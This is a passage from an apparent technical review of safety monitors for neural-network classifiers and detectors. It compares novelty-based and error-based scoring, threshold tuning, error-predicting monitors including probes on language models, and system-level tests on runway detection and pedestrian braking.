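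Novelty scores such as ViM can react strongly to changes in an image's appearance. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the network still labelled correctly with 98% confidence. ViM had scored the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the novel images, but it scored the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6% of them.

They also ran detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have not learned any distribution, so the detectors should score at chance. The detectors stayed close to chance on the new ImageNet classes, but they consistently rated heavily blurred images as novel and noisy ones as familiar. Some of the apparent success at detecting shifts may therefore come from simple image properties that affect activations even without training.

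### Should errors be the only target?

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should score monitors only on errors. Novelty is an unnecessary substitute for error when test images are labelled, because researchers can count the network's wrong predictions directly. Error scoring also avoids the question of where the training distribution ends, and it works with existing monitors and test images. Guérin and colleagues also recommend adding unfamiliar images to error tests, which researchers rarely do.

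*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and redefines the term according to whether an engineer can rely on the model's predictions. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) builds its scores from two distributions, one for inputs the model predicts correctly and one for inputs it predicts wrongly, and doesn't distinguish between kinds of shift.

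Evidence also suggests that novelty detection results are a poor guide to error detection. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) benchmarked methods on many kinds of medical image and found that those better at detecting novelty were not necessarily better at finding errors on familiar images. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* compared methods across several causes of error and found that a simple softmax score performed best overall.

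One objection to error scoring is that the score still depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester includes. The tester has to decide how many brightened photographs to include and how bright to make them, though no longer whether a moderately brightened one is out of distribution. Ferreira and colleagues, including Guérin, accept this point in their survey but still favour error scoring. They note that a monitor may catch errors better under some threats than others, and want engineers to test it against every threat that a safety analysis identifies.

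Another objection is that novelty flags have uses besides cancelling predictions. Yang and colleagues point out that data collection and continual learning, where a network keeps learning new classes, need a detector that finds new classes. Suppose a delivery company wants its vehicles to learn to recognise electric scooters. A monitor that flags blurred cyclists is good at catching errors, but the people labelling the flagged images would find few scooters. The survey also mentions storing flagged inputs for later labelling and retraining, for which mistakes on familiar classes and examples of new classes are both valuable.

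The right response to a flag can also depend on its cause. According to the survey, removing haze from the image can help with fog, and a backup sensor can replace a broken one. A better image will not help if the object belongs to a new class. Under an error score, a flag on a foggy car mislabelled "truck" and a flag on a dog, which belongs to a new class, count as equal successes, although the vehicle should respond to them differently.

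These objections are good reasons to keep the results for familiar, shifted and novel-class inputs separate instead of combining them into one error score. They don't justify using novelty scores to decide whether a monitor makes a system safer. Guérin and colleagues are right that only the error verdict measures that directly.

### A pooled example

A hypothetical test shows what a combined score can hide. For familiar images, it uses the counts from Cheng and colleagues' monitor at $\gamma = 2$: of 10,000 images, the network misclassifies 119 and the monitor flags 60, including 19 of the misclassified ones. The test also includes 500 invented images of new classes, and we assume the monitor flags 400 of them.

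| | Familiar | Novel class | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10,000 | 500 | 10,500 |
| Wrong predictions | 119 | 500 | 619 |
| Flags | 60 | 400 | 460 |
| Flags on wrong predictions | 19 | 400 | 419 |
| Flag precision | 32% | 100% | 91% |
| Error recall | 16% | 80% | 68% |
| Accepted-error rate | 1.0% | 100% | 2.0% |

A developer could truthfully report that 91% of the flags were justified and that the monitor caught 68% of all errors. Yet the monitor still misses 84% of the errors on familiar images. In a vehicle that rarely encounters anything new, nearly all the errors would be on familiar images.

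The pooled recall is an average weighted by errors. If group $i$ has $E_i$ wrong predictions and an error recall of $R_i$, then

$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i E_i R_i}{\sum_i E_i}.$$

Every novel-class image adds an error, while it takes about 84 familiar images to add one. A few novel images are therefore enough to dominate the result. With the monitor's behaviour in each group unchanged, the pooled scores depend on the number of novel images as follows:

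| Novel-class images added | Flag precision | Error recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 19% |
| 50 | 59% | 35% |
| 500 | 91% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 79% |

A test report should therefore list four counts for each group: inputs, wrong predictions, flags, and flags on wrong predictions. A reader can use these to calculate every measure in this section that uses a fixed threshold. An engineer who expects a different mix of groups in operation can reweight them, provided that the monitor behaves the same way within each group. Readers can also use the counts to judge how uncertain a percentage is. For example, the 16% recall on familiar images comes from 19 flags on 119 wrong predictions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 24%.

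Shifted inputs require all four counts, although two are redundant for novel-class inputs because every prediction on those is wrong. Suppose the tester instead adds 500 pictures of known road users in fog, the network labels 400 of them correctly, and the monitor again flags 400. The recall for unfamiliar images is 80%, the same as for the new classes. But only 100 of the foggy pictures are mislabelled, so the monitor's precision for detecting errors among them is at most 25%, and it is zero if the flagged pictures are the 400 that the network labelled correctly. Each type and strength of shift needs its own row because the network's accuracy may differ between them.

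The report should also identify the network version and state how the tester chose the threshold, in particular whether they used examples of the threat that appears in the test.

### Setting the threshold before the threat is known

A monitor can have a good AUROC and still perform badly because of its threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar inputs or 95% of correct predictions. Dang and colleagues asked whether tuning the threshold on examples of threats works better, and whether tuning on known threats helps against unknown ones.

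They used the same three familiar datasets, two kinds of network and nine threats as Guérin and colleagues, with four monitors: the box monitor, Mahalanobis distance, softmax confidence and energy. Errors were the targets throughout. Each threat in turn played the part of the one that the system would meet in operation. The researchers tuned the threshold on four different sets of images:

- familiar images only
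- familiar images and examples of the coming threat
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

They always tested on separate images, half of the familiar data and half of the examples of the coming threat.

Choosing thresholds to maximise the F1 score produced monitors that rejected every input in 116 of 864 runs. The experiments also tested two alternatives. One kept F1 but balanced the numbers of correct and wrong predictions in the tuning set. The other maximised the g-mean, $\sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$, where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has zero specificity, so its g-mean is also zero. Balanced F1 tended to produce cautious monitors that caught more errors, while the g-mean kept more correct predictions.

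The experiment tested both alternatives with four tuning sets and 216 combinations of monitor and threat, producing 1,728 outcomes. Thresholds tuned on examples of the coming threat did best overall, so a published result that relies on such examples probably overstates how well a monitor would handle unforeseen threats.

Examples of other threats did not substitute for examples of the threat being tested. When Dang and colleagues tuned the threshold with the g-mean, adding the eight other threats gave worse results than using familiar images alone. With balanced F1, adding them helped. They then compared the better option for each metric, which was familiar images alone for the g-mean and familiar images plus other threats for balanced F1. The familiar-only thresholds had better g-mean scores on the test, and F1 did not differ significantly. They therefore advise engineers who don't know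 what threats to expect to tune on familiar images alone and use the g-mean.

Examples of the threat a monitor will face lose their benefit when the engineer mixes them with examples of eight other threats. Thresholds tuned on the mixed set did no better than those tuned on the other eight threats alone, because the relevant examples were too small a part of the set.

Dang and colleagues illustrate this with a Mahalanobis monitor on CIFAR-10 and the FGSM adversarial attack. They chose this case because the tuning sets gave especially different results, so it is not typical. The monitor's AUROC was 0.848 throughout. The last column is calculated from the published figures, which imply that about 25% of the test predictions were wrong.

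| Tuning set (g-mean) | Error recall | Flag precision | Correct predictions rejected | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images only | 91% | 49% | 32% | about 4% |
| Familiar images and the same attack | 88% | 51% | 29% | about 5% |
| Familiar images and eight other threats | 61% | 57% | 16% | about 13% |

The other threats included unusual-looking images that the network labelled correctly. The tuning procedure raised the threshold to avoid rejecting these images, which led the monitor to accept many of the attacked images. Tuning on familiar images alone worked well against the attack, probably because FGSM changes an image very little.

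Tuning might still transfer between closely related threats, such as from one kind of blur to another. Dang and colleagues suggest testing this, since their experiment only added all eight other threats at once.

In the 2026 benchmark by Li, Sha and colleagues, the best threshold varied widely with the choice of novel data. When they paired softmax confidence with ReAct, the best confidence threshold was 0.927 with CIFAR-10 as the novel data and 0.371 with handwritten digits. The higher threshold would needlessly reject many correct predictions when the novel inputs are digits.

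### Joint scores since 2025

Li, Sha and colleagues designed their benchmark for cases in which one network is better at detecting novel inputs and another is better at detecting its own errors. They trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into each other. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at recognising handwritten digits as novel, but the standard network's confidence was a better guide to which familiar images it had mislabelled.

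Separate scores for novelty and error do not show which network is preferable overall. The joint F1 score treats accepted novel inputs and accepted familiar errors alike, but which network scores higher depends on the novelty score paired with the softmax confidence. The standard network had the higher joint F1 when the researchers used a novelty score called KLM. When they used the nearest-neighbour distance instead, the CutMix network scored higher on far novelty, 59.8 to 58.3, but still lower on near novelty, 66.6 to 67.7.

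Like the score in the pooled example, the joint score depends on how many novel images the tester includes, because each accepted novel image lowers its precision. The F1 scores for near and far novelty come from different collections, so a lower score for one does not by itself mean that its images are harder to detect.

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) sorts a robot's inspection attempts into successes, known kinds of failure and out-of-distribution cases, and reports accuracy for each category. The system uses one model trained on successes and another trained on failures. The success model detected every out-of-distribution case that the failure model detected, possibly because successful attempts resemble each other more than failed ones do.

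The Mahalanobis distance detected all the out-of-distribution cases at every threshold tested, but it tended to overfit the data used to set those thresholds. For most of the other measures, the scores of normal and out-of-distribution cases overlapped, so moving the threshold only changed which cases the system got wrong.

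## Monitors trained to predict errors

Most of the monitors described so far learn what normal activations look like and flag anything else. An engineer who has labelled data can instead train a monitor on the network's own mistakes:

1. Run the finished network on labelled images and store the hidden-layer activations for each image.
2. Mark each image "right" or "wrong" by comparing the network's prediction with the label.
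3. Train a second model, usually a small one, to predict this mark from the activations.
4. In operation, raise a flag when the second model's estimate of the probability of an error exceeds a threshold.

Such a monitor directly estimates the error probability $u(x)$ from Chow's rule, so nobody has to decide which inputs count as novel. But the estimate is reliable only for inputs like those in step 1, because the second model learns only from the network's mistakes on those inputs.

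### Where the errors come from

Training images are the most convenient source of labels, but a network makes few mistakes on them. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) reports an accuracy of 95.56% on the training images of CIFAR-100 and 65.96% on held-out images. If a monitor were trained on those training images, the network would be wrong on about 4% of the monitor's training examples, compared with about 34% of held-out images.

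The activations of training images are also misleading. Training continues until the network labels even most of the ambiguous training images correctly, so the monitor would learn to accept their activations, although the network often mislabels new images that produce similar activations. When training accuracy is near 100%, the monitor has hardly any errors to learn from, and the engineer needs labelled images that the network did not train on.

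However, holding out images leaves fewer for training the network, and a small held-out set may contain too few errors to train the monitor. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) compares the two sources, with 10% of the images held out. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, in percent, averaged over five runs. This area is roughly the flag precision averaged over all levels of error recall. A random monitor's score equals the network's error rate.

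| Data | Monitor trained on training images | Monitor trained on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, simple network | 59.7 | 38.2 |
| SVHN house numbers | 48.6 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

The held-out images helped only on CIFAR-100, and by less than the variation between runs. The number of errors probably explains most of this. On CIFAR-100, 5,000 held-out images would contain about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the 2,000 on the other 45,000 images. On MNIST, the networks were more than 97% accurate on both kinds of image, so 6,000 held-out images would contain fewer than 180 errors. An engineer therefore needs enough held-out errors, and collecting them takes more images when the network is highly accurate.

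### Learning the probability of the true class

ConfidNet, the monitor in this comparison, could learn from training images because its target is the probability that the network's softmax gives to the true class, rather than a right-or-wrong label. Suppose the road-user network gives an image of a cyclist 0.60 for "pedestrian", 0.35 for "cyclist" and 0.05 for the other classes combined. The softmax confidence is 0.60, but ConfidNet's target is 0.35. When the prediction is correct, the two numbers are the same.

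If the true class has a probability above 1/2, no other class can have more, so the prediction is correct. With $K$ classes, a probability below $1/K$ means that some other class has more, so the prediction is wrong. Between these limits, the prediction can be correct or wrong. With five classes, for example, 0.35 may or may not be the highest probability.

The true class is unknown in operation, so ConfidNet estimates the true-class probability from the activations. It has five layers attached to the network's last hidden layer, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and the true-class probability on labelled images. The two guarantees hold for the actual probability but not for ConfidNet's estimate.

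ConfidNet is trained to predict the probability that the network gave to the true class. This target also distinguishes among correct predictions, since one made at 0.55 was a closer call than one made at 0.99. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues obtained an area under the precision-recall curve of 45.4 with the softmax confidence, 48.0 with a monitor trained on right-or-wrong labels and 49.9 with ConfidNet. Training on right-or-wrong labels was therefore enough to get more than half of ConfidNet's gain over the softmax confidence.

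Training a copy of the network's earlier layers together with ConfidNet added another one to two points. The monitor then computes its own features from the image instead of reading the activations of the network it monitors, which doubles the computation.

Over five runs, ConfidNet detected errors with an AUROC of 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 87.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.2% and 85.9% for softmax confidence. These gains are modest but consistent, and they were measured only on in-distribution errors, because all the test images came from the same datasets as the training images.

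Corbière and colleagues warn that ConfidNet's estimates may become much worse on new kinds of image. They studied a network that was trained on video-game images to label every pixel of a street scene, then applied to real photographs. They added a training step that makes ConfidNet's outputs on the photographs resemble its outputs on the game images. They then used ConfidNet to choose which of the network's own labels to use when retraining the network. The extra step raised the retrained network's score for overlap with the true regions from 48.5 to 49.9, which is indirect evidence that ConfidNet's estimates had improved. The step requires unlabelled photographs from the new setting.

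### Comparing the layers

Other monitors check whether a network's hidden layers are consistent with its final prediction. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *DISSECTOR*, expect the network's confidence to grow from layer to layer on inputs it can handle, but not on other inputs. They train a small classifier on each of several hidden layers and combine the results. They describe the target as "unexpected conditions", which suggests novelty, but the set of inputs the network can handle is close to what Guérin and colleagues call the model scope. The average AUROC was 0.89.

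*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) introduced SelfChecker, which needs no extra classifiers. For each layer and class, SelfChecker uses the training images to estimate the density of that class's activations. Given a new input, it finds the class with the highest density at each layer, and it flags the network's prediction if most of the selected layers indicate a different class. In one example, a network labels a handwritten 6 as "1", while its three layers indicate 1, 6 and 6. SelfChecker flags the prediction because two of the three layers indicate a different class.

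Errors enter only when the engineer selects the layers. For each predicted class, the method tries every combination of layers on held-out images and keeps the one whose flags best match the network's errors, as measured by the F1 score. Xiao and colleagues tested on familiar classes only, so every target was an in-distribution error. These figures for CIFAR-10, calculated from their published rates, are for a network that misclassified 783 of 10,000 test images:

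| | Dissector | ConfidNet | SelfChecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags on errors | 421 | 338 | 386 |
| False alarms | 412 | 279 | 107 |
| Error recall | 54% | 43% | 49% |
| Flag precision | 51% | 55% | 78% |
| Accepted-error rate | 3.9% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Availability cost | 4.1% | 2.8% | 1.1% |

SelfChecker had the best F1 score, but Dissector caught more errors. Under Chow's weighting of errors and rejections, Dissector does better than SelfChecker if an accepted error is more than about ten times as bad as a rejection. Xiao and colleagues attribute ConfidNet's lower recall to the scarcity of errors in its training data.

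The monitors also differ in speed. Wang and colleagues report that Dissector adds 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds of running time. Xiao and colleagues measured 30 to 63 milliseconds for Dissector because they included the time its added classifiers take, which a vehicle would also have to wait for. SelfChecker took 26 to 43 milliseconds on the same networks.

One experiment tested whether held-out errors help to identify useful layers, using a network that made 625 errors on Fashion-MNIST. The monitor caught 209 of these errors with 230 false alarms when it used all 16 layers, and 317 with 329 false alarms when it used the layers selected on held-out errors. Randomly selected layers caught 280 but raised 482 false alarms, so the held-out errors did help.

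SelfChecker seems to need only a few errors to choose which layers to use. On MNIST, a small network was 99.36% accurate on the test images. At that accuracy, 10,000 held-out images would contain about 64 errors, or six per class. SelfChecker still caught 40 of the 64 errors on the test images, with 23 false alarms. It estimates densities from the 50,000 training images, so it needs the held-out errors only to choose among 255 combinations of eight layers.

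SelfChecker compares the densities of the classes with one another without checking whether any is high. If a dog's activations are far from those of every known class but nearest to "pedestrian" in most of the selected layers, the monitor accepts that label. Xiao and colleagues recommend checking for novelty separately before using SelfChecker. They report similar performance after adding slight random noise to the test images, but call this experiment preliminary.

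A monitor that detects errors cannot necessarily correct them. SelfChecker suggests a replacement label for each prediction it flags, but using these labels raised accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points on the ten-class datasets and lowered it by more than half a point on CIFAR-100.

### Bounds that exclude known errors

Cheng and colleagues' 2023 tutorial describes a design that falls between a box monitor and a trained error detector. The design came from a method for choosing test cases. For each class, the engineer looks at neuron values before the zeroing step and selects neurons whose values are always positive, or always negative, for that class. The engineer then sets an upper or lower bound for each selected neuron to exclude values that accompanied wrong predictions. In operation, the monitor raises a flag if too many neurons violate their bounds.

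Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0.4 to 3.0 for correctly labelled pedestrians and is 0.5 for a cyclist that the network misclassified as a pedestrian. A box built from the correctly labelled images contains the cyclist's value. Raising the lower bound to 0.6 excludes that value, along with those of a few real pedestrians, but the monitor need not flag an image for a single violation.

This design uses errors only to adjust the boundaries of a region defined by normal activations, so the monitor can still flag unusual activations that resemble no recorded error. But the errors come from the training images, and a network with nearly perfect training accuracy makes almost no errors on them. The tutorial does not report test results for this design.

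### Finding signs that a detector missed

An object detector can also fail by missing an object, such as a stop sign, which leaves no label for a monitor to accept or flag. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, found that the detector's hidden layers usually have raised activations where the missed sign is. Other parts of the scene also raise activations, so they trained a classifier to distinguish missed signs from these "imposters".

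The monitor looks for regions with raised activations where the detector reported nothing. To label the training examples, the researchers compared each region with the known positions of the signs and marked it as a failure if their overlap was at least half of their combined area. For each region, the classifier receives the highest activation in each channel of 33 layers, a total of 4,640 numbers.

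Rahman and colleagues trained both the detector and the monitor on Belgian street images. They tested them on other Belgian images and on German ones, in clear weather and with rain or fog added by software. The table gives the precision of the flags at a recall of 80%. The comparison classifier uses the image pixels in regions the detector had considered and rejected.

| Test images | Clear | Rain | Fog |
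|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian, monitor on activations | 90% | 89% | 77% |
| Belgian, classifier on pixels | 49% | 41% | 26% |
| German, monitor on activations | 91% | 83% | 79% |

The monitor transferred well to another country and fairly well to bad weather, which raised the share of Belgian signs the detector missed from 25% to between 50% and 60%. These tests changed how the images looked, but the failure was still a missed traffic sign.

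The figures overstate how well the monitor would work for a driver, for two reasons. First, recall is calculated only over missed signs that left a region of raised activations. If 10% of missed signs left no such region, a recall of 80% would mean that the monitor caught 72% of all missed signs. Second, precision is measured at 80% recall separately for each condition, and finding the right threshold for fog requires labelled images in fog. Rahman and colleagues reject the simpler fix of lowering the detector's own threshold because it would need retuning for each environment, but they don't report how their monitor performs in fog with a threshold chosen in clear weather.

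### Probes on language models

Researchers use the same approach on language models, which produce text one piece at a time. The second model is often a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations $h$ at one layer and turns it into a probability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from examples with known outcomes.

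*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, using activations from after the model had processed the question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on general trivia worked on other trivia questions and on different collections of factual questions, where they predicted correctness better than the model's stated confidence did. Their predictions became unreliable on questions that require mathematical reasoning. Such a probe estimates whether the model can handle a question, so it can't detect a slip made during the answer.

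Probes trained on mathematics do better on mathematics problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tests probes on several sets of these problems, where they predict whether the model will succeed before it answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, the probe scored 0.891 on the validation questions of a large general set and 0.846 on the test questions. On AIME, an American competition, its score fell from 0.867 on validation to 0.679 on the test. For gpt-oss-20b, the AIME score fell from 0.761 to 0.286. The AIME test has only 30 questions, so a few answers can change the score considerably. The validation scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used them to choose the layer and text position at which the probe reads the activations.

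A probe can transfer to a new setting if the kind of mistake stays the same. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes that were trained to detect wrong results in plain calculations and then applied, without further training, to calculations embedded in step-by-step reasoning. Their accuracy was about 85%, nearly the same as that of probes trained on such reasoning.

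For errors in reasoning more generally, a single layer may not contain enough information. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a linear probe on one layer averaged 59.5 across eight reasoning tasks, slightly better than the 55.1 obtained from the probability the language model gave to each candidate answer. The paper's own method, which uses the path of the activations through the layers, scored 73.1.

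Engineers can also build one-class monitors for language models, an approach called "mechanistic anomaly detection". They record the model's activations on trusted examples, and the detector flags an answer when the model's internal processing differs from what was recorded. The detector needs no labelled failures, so it could in principle catch a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. But a model can get a date wrong through the same processing that usually produces correct dates, and the detector may miss that error. It may also flag a correct answer because the question had an unusual format. As with an image classifier, a flag can therefore mean that the answer is wrong or only that the input is unusual.

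### Which failures the labels cover

Error labels train a monitor to predict errors directly, but only for the kinds of failures in its training data. The monitor for missed signs still worked in fog, and the arithmetic probes still worked inside longer reasoning. Both cases involved familiar kinds of mistakes in new settings. The trivia probes failed when the questions required a different ability.

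New classes are a harder case. In the earlier example, the label "pedestrian" was wrong on 91% of inputs with a certain appearance, most of which were dogs. An error monitor trained without dogs would learn an error rate of 10% for that appearance. Collecting more errors from the known classes would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 91%.

An engineer choosing between the two kinds of monitor therefore needs to know how many of the errors in operation will be of kinds already collected. Suppose that an error-trained monitor catches 50% of the errors of collected kinds and 10% of the others, while a one-class monitor catches 15% and 80%. If $s$ is the share of errors that are of collected kinds, the error-trained monitor has the higher recall when

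$$0.5s + 0.1(1-s) > 0.15s + 0.8(1-s),$$

which means when $s$ is above two thirds. A camera at a factory gate, where the same few vehicles pass every day, may well meet this condition. A car that drives into new cities may not, and its developers can't measure $s$ from the errors they have already collected.

The engineer can raise $s$ by adding photographs of dogs to the labelled collection, all marked "wrong". The monitor then learns to recognise dogs, and may also catch other animals whose activations are similar. Corbière and colleagues suggest creating artificial errors by heavily altering the training images, which would also provide more training examples when a network is very accurate and makes few errors of its own. Both methods require someone to choose which failures to add, so whether the monitor catches unforeseen ones still depends on chance. A one-class monitor doesn't require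 that choice, but it flags the correctly labelled car in fog as well as the dog.

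## Experiments on whole systems

Some errors matter less than others, which the share of errors a monitor catches doesn't reflect. For example, a car that mislabels a dog as a pedestrian still brakes. A monitor's effect on a vehicle's safety depends on what the vehicle does with a wrong label and what it does instead when the monitor raises a flag. To measure that effect, researchers have to test the monitor together with the rest of the system, or at least estimate how the system would respond.

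### Measuring consequences

Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for this purpose. For an input $x$, let $S(x)$ be the safety that the system can expect after the prediction, with points deducted for a later collision, for example. Let $M(x)$ be the progress it can expect with its task. The subscript $f$ stands for the network alone, $f,m$ for the network with its monitor, and $f^*$ for a network that is always right. Averaged over all inputs, the measures are

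$$\text{safety gain} = \mathbb{E}\,[S_{f,m}(x) - S_f(x)],$$
$$\text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}\,[S_{f^*}(x) - S_{f,m}(x)],$$
$$\text{availability cost} = \mathbb{E}\,[M_f(x) - M_{f,m}(x)].$$

The safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and the residual hazard is what remains. Their sum is the hazard of the network without a monitor. If the monitor's interventions do more harm than they prevent, the safety gain is negative.

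In the simplest case, each accepted error reduces safety by one unit and each rejected correct prediction reduces progress by one unit, so the measures can be computed by counting inputs. The safety gain is the share of all inputs on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its prediction. Dividing it by the network's error rate gives the error recall.

An engineer can also weight errors by how hazardous they are. Guérin and colleagues point out that misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit is worse than misreading a 30 limit as a 20 limit. Suppose a network makes the first error 10 times and the second 90 times, and the engineer assigns a hazard of 1 to each misread stop sign and 0.01 to each misread speed limit, for a total of 10.9. A monitor that flags only 80 of the misread speed limits has an error recall of 80% but removes 7% of the hazard. A monitor that flags only nine of the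 misread stop signs has an error recall of 9% but removes 83% of the hazard.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to a system that uses a camera to help an aircraft land. A small object detector, YOLOv5-n, draws a box around the runway in each image, and other software would calculate the aircraft's position from the box. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of them used in training. An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or draws a box that doesn't match it closely enough.

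By this rule, 20.2% of the images had an error. (This doesn't quite fit the detector's published recall of 78.1%. Each image contains exactly one runway, so the detector should have failed on at least 21.9% of them.)

They tested three monitors, alone and in combination:

- The operating-condition monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft's position and angles fit the approach for which the detector was designed.
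- The input monitor calculates four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training data.
- The activation monitor is a box monitor on the last layer before the output, built only from correct detections.

The first three columns of figures are published percentages of all images. The last two are calculated from them.

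| Monitor | Errors removed | Errors left | Correct predictions rejected | Flag precision | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% | 19.6% |
| Input statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% | 17.7% |

Each monitor removed about a fifth of the errors, but the activation monitor reduced availability by less than half as much as either of the others. Flagging images at random would give a precision of 20.2%, so the other two monitors were hardly better than chance. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and removed almost half of the errors, but the predictions they accepted were only slightly more reliable than those of the detector without a monitor.

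Dario and colleagues take the combined result as evidence that the monitors complement each other, which I think goes too far. Together, the three monitors removed 9.7 points. They would have removed 10.2 if they caught errors independently of one another, and 12.7, the sum of their individual reductions, if each caught a separate kind of error.

The experiment also weights all errors equally, so a box that just fails the matching rule counts as much as a missed runway. It evaluates each image separately, although an aircraft's camera takes many images during one approach.

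### When the images are corrupted

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths each. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the operating-condition monitor could not detect the change. These are some of the results for the other two monitors, again in percent of all images:

| Corruption | Errors without monitor | Input monitor: errors removed | Input monitor: correct rejected | Activation monitor: errors removed | Activation monitor: correct rejected |
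|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Strong brightness | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

Under the strongest noise, the input monitor removed every error by rejecting every image. It did the same in four of the other fourteen tests. Rejecting every image is reasonable when four out of five predictions are wrong, but in strong fog the monitor rejected 95% of the images although the detector was right on 71%. The specification limits the detector to clear daylight, so an engineer may want the fog images rejected anyway because they fall outside the permitted conditions. In that case, the flag is not evidence of an error.

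The activation monitor removed only 4.7 of the 81.6 points under the strongest noise. The predictions it flagged were wrong less often (36%) than those it accepted (89%). One possible explanation is that this monitor checks the activations belonging to each box the detector draws, so it has nothing to check if noise keeps the detector from finding the runway. Dario and colleagues give a more general reason, that disturbances affecting the network also affect a monitor that depends on it.

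The results also fit the argument by Dario and colleagues that one cannot tell from an anomaly in the activations whether the input or the network caused it. The activation monitor flagged 10.6% of the clean images and 13.2% of the noisiest ones, so its output was of little use for telling whether an input was abnormal. Running the input monitor first narrows down the cause of a flag, but that monitor checks only four properties of the image, which an unfamiliar vehicle on the runway would hardly change.

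Judging activation monitors by errors is right here because the aircraft loses a prediction each time a monitor raises a flag. The same reason applies to monitors that examine only the input, and Dario and colleagues score all three by errors. Not knowing what caused a flag would not be enough reason on its own, because an engineer could still test the monitor on novelty.

### A different meaning of "out of model scope"

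Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, also monitor a network that locates runways. They use "out of model scope" to mean that the network's activations lack the features needed for the task, such as those for runway edges and threshold markings. This is different from a wrong prediction, because the activations can contain all these features and the network can still misplace a corner of the runway.

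Their network divides an image into 256 patches and estimates the positions of the runway's four corners. They break down each patch's activations into a few "atoms" from a dictionary of 512 directions in activation space. The images come from two flight or terrain simulators and two satellite services, so they could check which atoms depend on image style. They call an atom "contentful" if it is active about equally often in all four sources and "stylistic" otherwise, splitting the atoms at the median. About 82% of the weight in the network's final step falls on contentful atoms.

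The monitor looks at which atoms are active in a summary of the whole image. With $a_j = 1$ if atom $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, it estimates the probability that the input is in scope as

$$P(\text{in scope}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j)}}, \qquad b \le 0,\; \beta_j \ge 0.$$

Because of the sign constraints, an active atom can only make the monitor more likely to accept the prediction, and the monitor never rates an image with none of the selected atoms as more likely to be in scope than out of scope. Training kept 34 of the 512 atoms, 78% of them contentful, and the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96.

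That score measures how well the monitor separates images that contain the runway from crops of the same images that leave out all four of the runway's corners. The network cannot be right on such a crop, so the test resembles one with novel classes. It doesn't measure whether the monitor catches errors on images that do show the runway. According to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. The network's average error was above 1.9 pixels on half of the test images.

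The share of weight on contentful atoms is also weak evidence of accuracy. A network trained from scratch had almost the same share, 80%, but its mean error was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4. The researchers included activations on the test images when they built the dictionary, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new runways.

### Braking for a pedestrian

Both landing experiments used stored images, so a flag could not change what happened next. Guérin and colleagues ran a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions determine what it sees next. In the CARLA driving simulator, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if its detector draws a pedestrian box that overlaps a critical region in front of the car. The monitor checks image contrast and whether the boxes in successive frames are consistent, and does not use activations. The car also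 brakes if the monitor raises a flag.

The researchers ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

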